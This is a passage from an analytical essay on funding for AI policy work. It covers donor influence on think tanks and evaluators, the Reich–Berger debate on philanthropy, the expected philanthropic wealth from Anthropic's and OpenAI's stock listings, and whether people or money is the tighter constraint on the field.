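Tarbell's rules protect its independence from AI companies but not from the companies' critics. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2025, Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the institute. NBC disclosed the connection. According to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and when OpenAI attacked its funding, Tarbell's director replied that the company was avoiding the facts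 Tarbell's fellows had reported.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that many were about AI's harms. It didn't compare them with articles by other technology reporters at the same outlets, who also write about harms. Without that comparison, the review provides little evidence of how the funding affected coverage.

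Apollo Research, which also tests models, disagrees with METR about payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in established industries. But a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can choose a more lenient one the next year.

Political donations by Anthropic and its staff count against the simplest theory of self-interest, because they help people who want to regulate the company. By March, staff had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety law, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who also backs regulation. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports such candidates. A cynic would answer that Anthropic can cope with rules that would hurt its rivals. On the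 other side, Leading the Future, a political network that wants lighter rules, has raised more than $140 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

### Private power or ordinary giving?

Even if every think tank reached its own conclusions, wealthy people would still decide which think tanks exist. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, and Coefficient's Alexander Berger have argued about whether this is legitimate for some 15 years. They debated it again in July 2026 at an event held by a magazine that Coefficient funds, which published the discussion as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*

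Reich defines large philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". That makes it a form of power, which he thinks deserves scrutiny in a democracy even when the donor is generous. He imagines Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum, liking it, and launching a pilot in American schools. Reich has ideas about education too, but he can't impose them on anyone. The tax system also subsidises the donor's choice.

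Reich would keep large philanthropy because it can fund projects that may take decades to show results. Companies neglect these projects because they need profits, and politicians neglect them because they need to win the next election. Donors can fund them as experiments, collect evidence and ask a legislature to adopt what works. In his view, philanthropy should "audition" for public approval, and the donor should approach government as a humble petitioner.

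Berger began his career helping people who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He sees a billionaire's giving as largely the same activity on a larger scale, since both kinds of donor are acting on their idea of a good world. He thinks demanding a public justification for all of this giving leaves too little room for personal freedom.

Berger's other, more practical argument is that markets serve people who can pay and elections serve people who can vote. Children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine can't pay for it or vote in the United States. People who would move to a city if it built more housing can't vote in its council elections, and farm animals can't vote anywhere. Even a perfectly run democracy would neglect these groups, so he thinks philanthropy has much more to do than run experiments.

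Reich accepts that giving expresses a donor's values, but asks why that should earn tax breaks and freedom from oversight. He admits that his theory fits giving abroad less well because there is no global democracy to approve such giving. He considers it worthwhile but second best, since lasting solutions need a working government in the country concerned. He also thinks giving becomes more dangerous when donors try to change public policy, as funders of AI policy work do.

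Berger's claim that large and small gifts are alike is the weaker part of his case. He noted himself that the tax system gives rich donors a much larger subsidy than people who make small gifts, and a small donor can't create a think tank. His point about neglected groups is stronger, and it applies to AI. American rules on advanced models could affect people in Kenya or people not yet born, who can't vote in American elections. But they didn't choose the donors who claim to help them either, so those donors should at least explain their decisions publicly.

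Reich's test works well for a think tank that publishes a model bill, because legislators can read the bill and reject it. It works less well for congressional fellows, because donors who fund work on a bill may also pay some of the staff who advise legislators on it.

### How to limit donors' influence

The simplest protection is to have several donors. A think tank with a $3 million budget that gets 70% of it from one funder has $900,000 left if that funder leaves. With five equal donors, it would still have $2.4 million after losing one, so it could risk offending one of them. This works only if the donors think for themselves, and CAIP's experience suggests that many AI safety funders rely on the same people's opinions. METR has done better than most by adding older foundations such as Pew and Packard.

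An **endowment**, a fund whose returns pay for an organisation's work, gives more independence. A think tank that spends $5 million a year would need an endowment of $125 million if it drew 4% annually. Few donors will commit that much to one group, and an endowed group can continue for decades after its work stops being useful. A ten-year grant gives much of the same freedom for less money, as long as the donor can't cancel it over a disagreement.

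Disclosure takes little effort, and every organisation should name its large donors and the share of its budget that each provides. But disclosure can still leave gaps. Tax filings compiled by Grantable, a fundraising database, show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, but $14 million came through two organisations that manage donor-advised funds, and the filings don't show whose money it was. Some of it could have come from the donors behind Good Ventures.

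Readers may also make poor use of funding disclosures. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure doesn't remove bias, though it helps journalists and rival think tanks check for it.

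Refusing some gifts makes most sense for organisations that judge particular companies. A written rule helps, because turning down a million dollars under a policy is easier than deciding whether a friend's money is tainted. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact lists warning signs for its staff, records its checks and has its trustees review the rules every two years, according to its *Donation refusal policy*. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from AI company staff at the AI safety nonprofits Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI. A university centre with a broader remit can reasonably choose differently. Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy*, for example, allows gifts from companies.

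Public money can replace the most awkward private gifts. METR gets some of its funding from Britain's AI Security Institute, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice. Congress could also pay for its own AI fellows. Fifteen fellows at Horizon's current mid-level salary of $130,000 would cost just under $2 million a year. Zwetsloot himself says fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs this expertise permanently. But governments have their own interests, and an evaluator that depends on a government for money may hesitate to criticise its ministers or a company it favours.

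The most promising arrangement for evaluators stops the companies being evaluated from choosing their evaluator, even if they fund the work. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, with a public body choosing which evaluator examines each one. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because there are only about five leading companies and a handful of capable evaluators, but the companies could no longer choose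 a lenient evaluator.

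## Are people or money the tighter constraint?

A fair comparison is between what one more suitable hire would add and what the same money would add elsewhere. Suppose a think tank's next hire would cost $250,000 a year and produce work worth $600,000 to the field, while the best other use of that money would produce work worth $400,000. The think tank should make the hire, and its constraint is either the person or the money, whichever it lacks.

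Two organisations can face opposite constraints on the same day, as in this invented example.

| | Think tank | Lobbying group |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the bank for new posts | $1 million | none |
| Suitable candidates ready to start | none | three |
| Annual cost of the next hire | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Value of that person's work | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| What one more suitable candidate would add | $600,000 | nothing |
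| What the money for one more post would add | almost nothing | $500,000 |

Moving $200,000 from the think tank to the lobbying group would gain the field half a million dollars' worth of work, but the donors' conditions or tax law may prevent the transfer. A survey that averaged the two directors' answers would find people and money about equally scarce, which is not true of either organisation.

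The comparison depends on how much the next hire would add, which may be much less than the average. If ten people produce work worth $5 million, the average is $500,000 each. An eleventh might add only $100,000 if the one research manager already supervises as many people as she can. Donors mostly see the average. These values are also always guesses, because this kind of policy advice has no market price.

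### Ten years of argument

In 2015 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, argued that people who wanted to do the most good should worry more about talent gaps than funding gaps. Many effective altruists were then "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs to donate. Todd thought this was often a mistake, because large donors such as Good Ventures still had billions of dollars to give, while the organisations they wanted to support were struggling to find staff.

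Surveys seemed to support him. In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked a few dozen leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. Typical answers were around $1 million for a junior employee and several million for a senior one, far more than the organisations paid them.

Critics soon pointed out that these figures were for people the leaders had already found and trained, whereas an applicant needs to know what the next hire would add after the cost of finding and training them. The answers also depended on how much each organisation needed more money, as well as on how much its leaders valued their staff. If a rich organisation can turn an extra dollar into only 20 cents' worth of useful work, its director should demand $2 million to give up an employee whose work is worth $400,000. A poor organisation might give up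 the same employee for $400,000.

Readers also asked why organisations that valued staff so highly didn't hire faster or pay more. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours answered in 2019 that managers had little time to supervise new people and that a bad hire could do real damage. By then many applicants felt misled. One described applying to effective altruist organisations for a year without getting a job. Todd had already tried to correct the impression that anyone talented would find work by explaining that the gaps were in particular skills. The surveys covered the whole effective altruism movement, including global health and animal welfare, so they are weak evidence about AI policy.

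The best account of the problem in AI policy comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking when he published *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* in 2021. Longtermism is the view that helping the far future go well is a moral priority. Muehlhauser wrote that since about 2015 his team had struggled to find good enough grants to spend money as fast as it wanted, and he named three bottlenecks.

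The first was that very few people shared the longtermist outlook, and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. He put the number of committed longtermists at a few thousand worldwide, compared with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States.

The second was that nobody knew which goals to pursue. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. The third followed from the other two. Research might clarify the goals, but it was hard to define a project so that researchers without a longtermist outlook would answer the question he cared about.

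This argument depends mostly on uncertainty about goals. If a funder knows that tracking chips would make the world safer, it can pay any competent engineer to design a tracker, whatever the engineer thinks about the far future. A funder that doesn't know what would help has to find people who will judge each new question the way it would, and few such people exist. Part of the talent shortage was therefore a shortage of knowledge, which hiring alone would not fix. Muehlhauser warned that several people, himself included, had tried for years to settle these strategic questions without much success.

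His account also explains why a willing funder may leave money unspent. Open Philanthropy made a grant only if it expected enough benefit per dollar. Otherwise it preferred to fund another cause or wait for better opportunities. "We can't find good people" can therefore mean that good people are available, but the funder expects to do more with the money later.

Uncertainty about goals has probably eased the most since 2021. California has an incident-reporting law, and Congress has three detailed proposals for regulating advanced AI. A funder can now pay for work on a particular clause without first deciding whether AI progress should slow down, which people in the field still disagree about.

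Money seemed plentiful when Muehlhauser wrote. That summer Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to causes favoured by effective altruists, and that this sum had grown much faster than the number of people in the movement. Roughly a third of the money was the fortune of the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Their Future Fund opened in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps up to $1 billion.

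FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received the money they expected, and others had to give money back. Effective Ventures, GovAI's parent sponsor at the time, repaid about $27 million. Shares in Meta, the source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, had fallen by around three quarters from their peak a year earlier. Open Philanthropy briefly paused most new grants of this kind and then raised its standard for making them.

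The field had about as many capable people in December 2022 as in October, but its organisations could afford to hire far fewer of them. The Center for AI Policy similarly went from lacking staff in 2024 to lacking money in 2025. Any claim about which constraint is tighter needs a date, because the answer can change within weeks in a field with so few large donors.

### The $37 billion estimate

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, revived the argument in May 2026. According to Smith, she estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of this each year, they would give away $37 billion annually.

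To show how hard it would be to spend such sums well, Ransohoff calculated that $50 billion a year would fund 5,000 Institutes for Progress at $10 million each. The real institute has roughly 30 staff and began with two founders, so 5,000 copies would need about 150,000 staff and 10,000 founders. Ransohoff meant the comparison to sound absurd, and wanted people to start building organisations before the money arrived.

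The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes an article arguing that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and another that proposes developing and delivering new vaccines for the world's poorest people. Vaccine programmes can absorb large sums because much of the money buys doses, refrigerators and clinical trials. AI policy work consists almost entirely of people's time, so Ransohoff's worry about absorbing the money applies to it much more strongly.

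Some people who run charities raised a different objection. The United States already has more than 1.5 million charities, most of them small, and $50 billion would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000 a year. Few of these charities could analyse a frontier model, but some have spent decades dealing with state legislatures on consumer or employment law. A legal aid group that knows the insurance committee might need only one extra person to work on AI. Donors who look only for new organisations led by people they know will underestimate how much money the field can use.

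Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving accepts Ransohoff's figures as rough orders of magnitude but finds the sums less strange than she does. In the discussion published by Asterisk, he pointed out that even $40 billion a year would add less than 10% to American charitable giving. Donors could spend it all on replacing the foreign aid programmes that the US government cut in 2025, which came to about the same amount. But $40 billion is also about what five Gates Foundations would spend in a year, and Berger called starting that many "a really big ongoing challenge".

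Berger says Coefficient has about 180 employees. It is on course to give away $2 billion this year, or about $11 million per employee. At that rate, spending $37 billion would take about 3,300 people. The shortage of grantmakers would then affect every cause these donors support, not just AI. Competition for grantmakers has already begun. Berger told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation had hired away his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on AI and disease.

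### How much of it will arrive?

Berger's main doubt about the $37 billion is that it depends on the share prices of two volatile companies. Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market supported this doubt. The company sold its shares at $83 on 18 November and began trading the next day, valued at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. The shares then rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*). On paper, the founders' pledge gained about $38 billion that week, slightly more than Ransohoff expected all these donors to give in a year, and it could fall just as fast.

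Very little of this wealth is available to give yet. Existing stockholders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares in the main offering, according to Anthropic (2026). They received about $2 billion, and nearly all the rest of the proceeds went to the company. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, Pollard reports. The founders could also change their minds, because their pledge is voluntary and revocable, as Canelakes points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

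OpenAI hasn't listed. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026), but its president, Greg Brockman, said last month that it would be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). It now expects to list in the first half of that year. It is also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed too little interest, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

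The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is the largest single part of the expected wealth, and estimates of its value differ widely. Ransohoff put it at about $220 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. At the valuation OpenAI is now seeking, 26% would be worth $325 billion. The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, so it may not want to sell its shares quickly, even at a good price.

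Rob Reich, the Stanford political theorist, doubts that donors will spend 10% a year. He told Berger that even the wealthy have tended to give away only about 1% or 1.5% a year, despite public campaigns for them to give more. Ransohoff's 10% applies to money already set aside for philanthropy, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Reich's figure is a better guide to the shares that Anthropic's founders still own than to money in a foundation, since private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year.

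The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so that rule doesn't currently apply to it, though Berger suspects it eventually will. Reich says the foundation has promised to give $1 billion by the end of 2026. That is less than half a percent of a $220 billion stake. The foundation has only recently begun giving on this scale, but at that pace its giving would be much closer to Reich's figure than to Ransohoff's.

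Reich and Berger also disagree about donor-advised funds, which Reich calls a scandal. The law sets no minimum payout for them, and the companies that run them earn fees on whatever stays invested. Reich expects wealth advisers to recommend them to young Anthropic employees who have no time to choose charities. Berger replied that the average fund pays out around 20% a year, far more than a typical foundation. Reich accepted a range of 15% to 20% but noted that the average includes accounts that pay nothing for decades. Among accounts of equal size, for example, the average would be 20% if half paid out 40% and the other half paid nothing.

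Reich also gave a reason why Ransohoff's estimate might be too low. Donors who believe AI will transform the world within ten years have little reason to save for 2050, so they may spend much faster than earlier philanthropists did. Others are sceptical. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compares the excitement with earlier hopes for the Giving Pledge and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and predicts a smaller effect than people expect.

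In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced another large source of money, a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline, so the fund depends on the share price even more than the founders' pledge does. The company mentioned large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers affected by AI as possible uses. A week later, it had not decided who would receive the money or how the fund would choose recipients, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

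The fund will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. Anthropic chose this restriction, since it set the fund up as a limited liability company instead of a charity, which means the fund could legally pay for lobbying. The restriction should reassure people who fear that an AI company would use philanthropy to write its own rules. But it means one of the largest new pools of money can support policy research but not groups that lobby legislators to act on it.

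### Between 370 posts and 2,500

Suppose donors spend $37 billion a year and 2% of it, or $740 million, goes to AI policy work. A post might cost $300,000 a year including salary, benefits, office and management, which is about what GovAI spent per full-time staff member in 2025. The money would pay for about 2,500 posts, but far fewer if donors spent at a lower rate.

| Share of the $370 billion spent each year | Total giving | 2% for AI policy | Posts at $300,000 |
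|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion | $740 million | about 2,500 |
| 5%, roughly the minimum for a private foundation | $18.5 billion | $370 million | about 1,200 |
| 1.5%, the top of Reich's range | $5.6 billion | $111 million | 370 |

If the field's specialist organisations employ 500 people, the 370 posts in the bottom row would increase their staff by about three quarters. The field has recently grown by very roughly 70% a year, and at that rate it could fill those posts in about a year. Money and people would then be roughly in balance, though good applicants might still go without a job.

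In the top row, the field would grow to about six times its present size. At 70% growth a year, this would take a little over three years. But if growth depends on experienced managers, whose number might double every four years, it would take about ten years. People would be the tighter constraint for most of that time. A donor who spent the full $740 million in the first year would have to fund weak projects or bid up the salaries of existing staff.

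The 2% is a guess. Coefficient's AI governance grants in 2025 were roughly a tenth of its total giving, if Green-Lowe's estimate of more than $100 million a year is right. The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent much of its money on community services, the arts and health. Berger expects new donors to give well under half of their money to existing funders such as Coefficient, so Coefficient's priorities may not show how new donors will spend the rest.

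The timing of the money matters as much as the total. Most of it can't arrive before the spring of 2027, and some may never come. Berger therefore advises donors with cash today to spend it faster, to fill good funding gaps now and to build organisations that can use the later money. A grant that pays for two research managers in 2026 could let the field employ eight more juniors in 2028. The same grant made in 2028 might only add to the competition among donors for managers who already have jobs. If nobody funds an organisation's growth, it can be short of money this year and short of people two years later.

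### Does only lobbying lack money?

Green-Lowe's answer is that researchers have plenty of money but advocates don't. Doubling the roughly 56 full-time advocates he counted in the United States would cost about $17 million a year at $300,000 each. That is 2% of the AI policy money in the optimistic case above and 15% in the pessimistic one, so if the funding gap persists, it won't be because there is too little philanthropy overall.

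The rules attached to the money are a better explanation. Tax law favours gifts for research, and Anthropic's new fund excludes lobbying. Anthropic's donation-matching programme for employees may widen the gap. According to Olson, it added three dollars for each dollar early employees gave. Such schemes usually cover only charities. If this one does too, an employee could turn $100 of shares into $400 for a think tank but only $100 for a lobbying group.

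Anthropic justified its February gift to Public First Action by saying that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The fundraising of Leading the Future, the network that wants lighter rules, supports this claim. But these groups spend most of their money on influencing elections, not on people who can explain model weights to a committee lawyer, so political donations could rise without easing the shortage of lobbyists.

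Money wasn't always the limit for advocates either. The Center for AI Policy, for example, had trouble hiring in 2024. But advocacy groups can recruit experienced lobbyists from outside the AI field. Washington has around 13,000 registered federal lobbyists, and many of them could learn enough about AI in a few months to argue for a particular bill. Policy research has no comparable pool of people who can judge whether the bill is a good idea. With more of the right kind of money, advocacy could probably grow faster than research.

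### Political will

Another answer is that neither people nor money matters much until politicians want to act. Two cases support this view. Lobbyists contributed little to the American environmental law of 1969, and no think tank could have prevented this year's turmoil at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

The value of policy staff depends on political will. Suppose that when Congress passes an AI law, a good policy group raises the chance that the law works well from 40% to 50%. In a year when Congress has a 5% chance of acting, the group's expected contribution is half a percentage point. In a year when that chance is 50%, the same staff and budget contribute five points.

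A lack of political will reduces the value of both people and money, so it doesn't tell a donor which is scarcer. It does suggest using both where governments are ready to act, which for much of 2025 meant California more than the federal government. Even in California, political will was not enough by itself, since Newsom still needed outside experts and legislative staff to produce a law he would sign.

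Donors can't wait for political will to appear either. A group that starts hiring when Congress becomes interested may need a year to assemble a team, and the main decisions could be made by then. Muehlhauser gave similar advice to individuals in 2021. He expected a "crunch time" for AI, most likely beginning between 2025 and 2060, and suggested spending the years before it building the credibility to influence decisions. An organisation that does this needs donors who will pay its salaries through years with few victories, and the Center for AI Policy failed to persuade its donors to do so.

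Money can also create some political will, though nobody knows how much. Anthropic describes its donation to Public First Action partly as an attempt to "raise the salience" of the debate. The group supports export controls on chips and transparency rules for developers, and opposes overriding state laws without stronger federal safeguards. If campaigns like this make legislators more interested in AI, demand will grow for people who can draft and check bills, and the talent constraint will tighten.

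Government has its own funding constraint, which private donors can do little to ease. CAISI's budget is only about the size of GovAI's, but federal agencies generally can't accept private donations to hire more staff. Reich noted that Ransohoff's plan includes donors, intermediaries and founders but leaves out government, whose budget is far larger than all philanthropy. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America, has argued that the new donors should spend heavily on making government work better. In AI policy, this could mean paying for proposals to speed up hiring and clearances, so that Congress would get more from the staff it funds.

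### Can higher pay turn money into people?

An economist would expect a shortage of people to shrink if employers paid more. Some evidence supports this. The UK AI Security Institute had success with pay allowances, while the Center for AI Policy attracted weak applicants when it offered less. The leaders who told 80,000 Hours that they valued a senior employee at several million dollars could presumably have offered another $70,000 a year.

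Raising pay to attract more people costs more than their salaries, because employers usually have to raise pay for existing staff too. Suppose 500 specialists earn an average of $130,000 and their employers raise this to $200,000 to attract 100 more people. The raises cost $35 million and the new salaries $20 million, so each additional person costs $550,000 a year. If only 25 people come, each costs $1.6 million. Nobody has measured how many would come. At $550,000, the policy looks worthwhile for senior staff but doubtful for junior researchers, who already apply in large numbers.

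Employers could save most of that money by raising pay only for the posts they can't fill, such as research managers and directors of government affairs. Existing managers would notice, but there are far fewer of them than analysts. Coefficient already pays its grantmakers well and still reports a shortage, so higher pay may not be enough to attract people with the rarest combinations of skills.

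Higher pay also adds nobody to the field if it only moves people between organisations. When one think tank hires a manager from another, the second is left with a vacancy. The field gains more when the new person comes from a law firm, a company or an unrelated part of government, where there are many more experienced people. Better pay particularly helps to attract mid-career people with mortgages, who may like the work but can't afford a large salary cut. A donor could encourage hiring from outside the field by putting a condition on a salary grant, for example that the post go to someone who has not worked in AI policy before.

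Public agencies' pay for policy analysts now compares well with that of think tanks. If donors raised think tank salaries to $200,000, the advantage would reverse, and CAISI would find it even harder to keep its policy staff. Nonprofits could partly make up for this by lending people to agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and still paying them the higher salary. Critics of donor-funded congressional fellows would probably object to that too.
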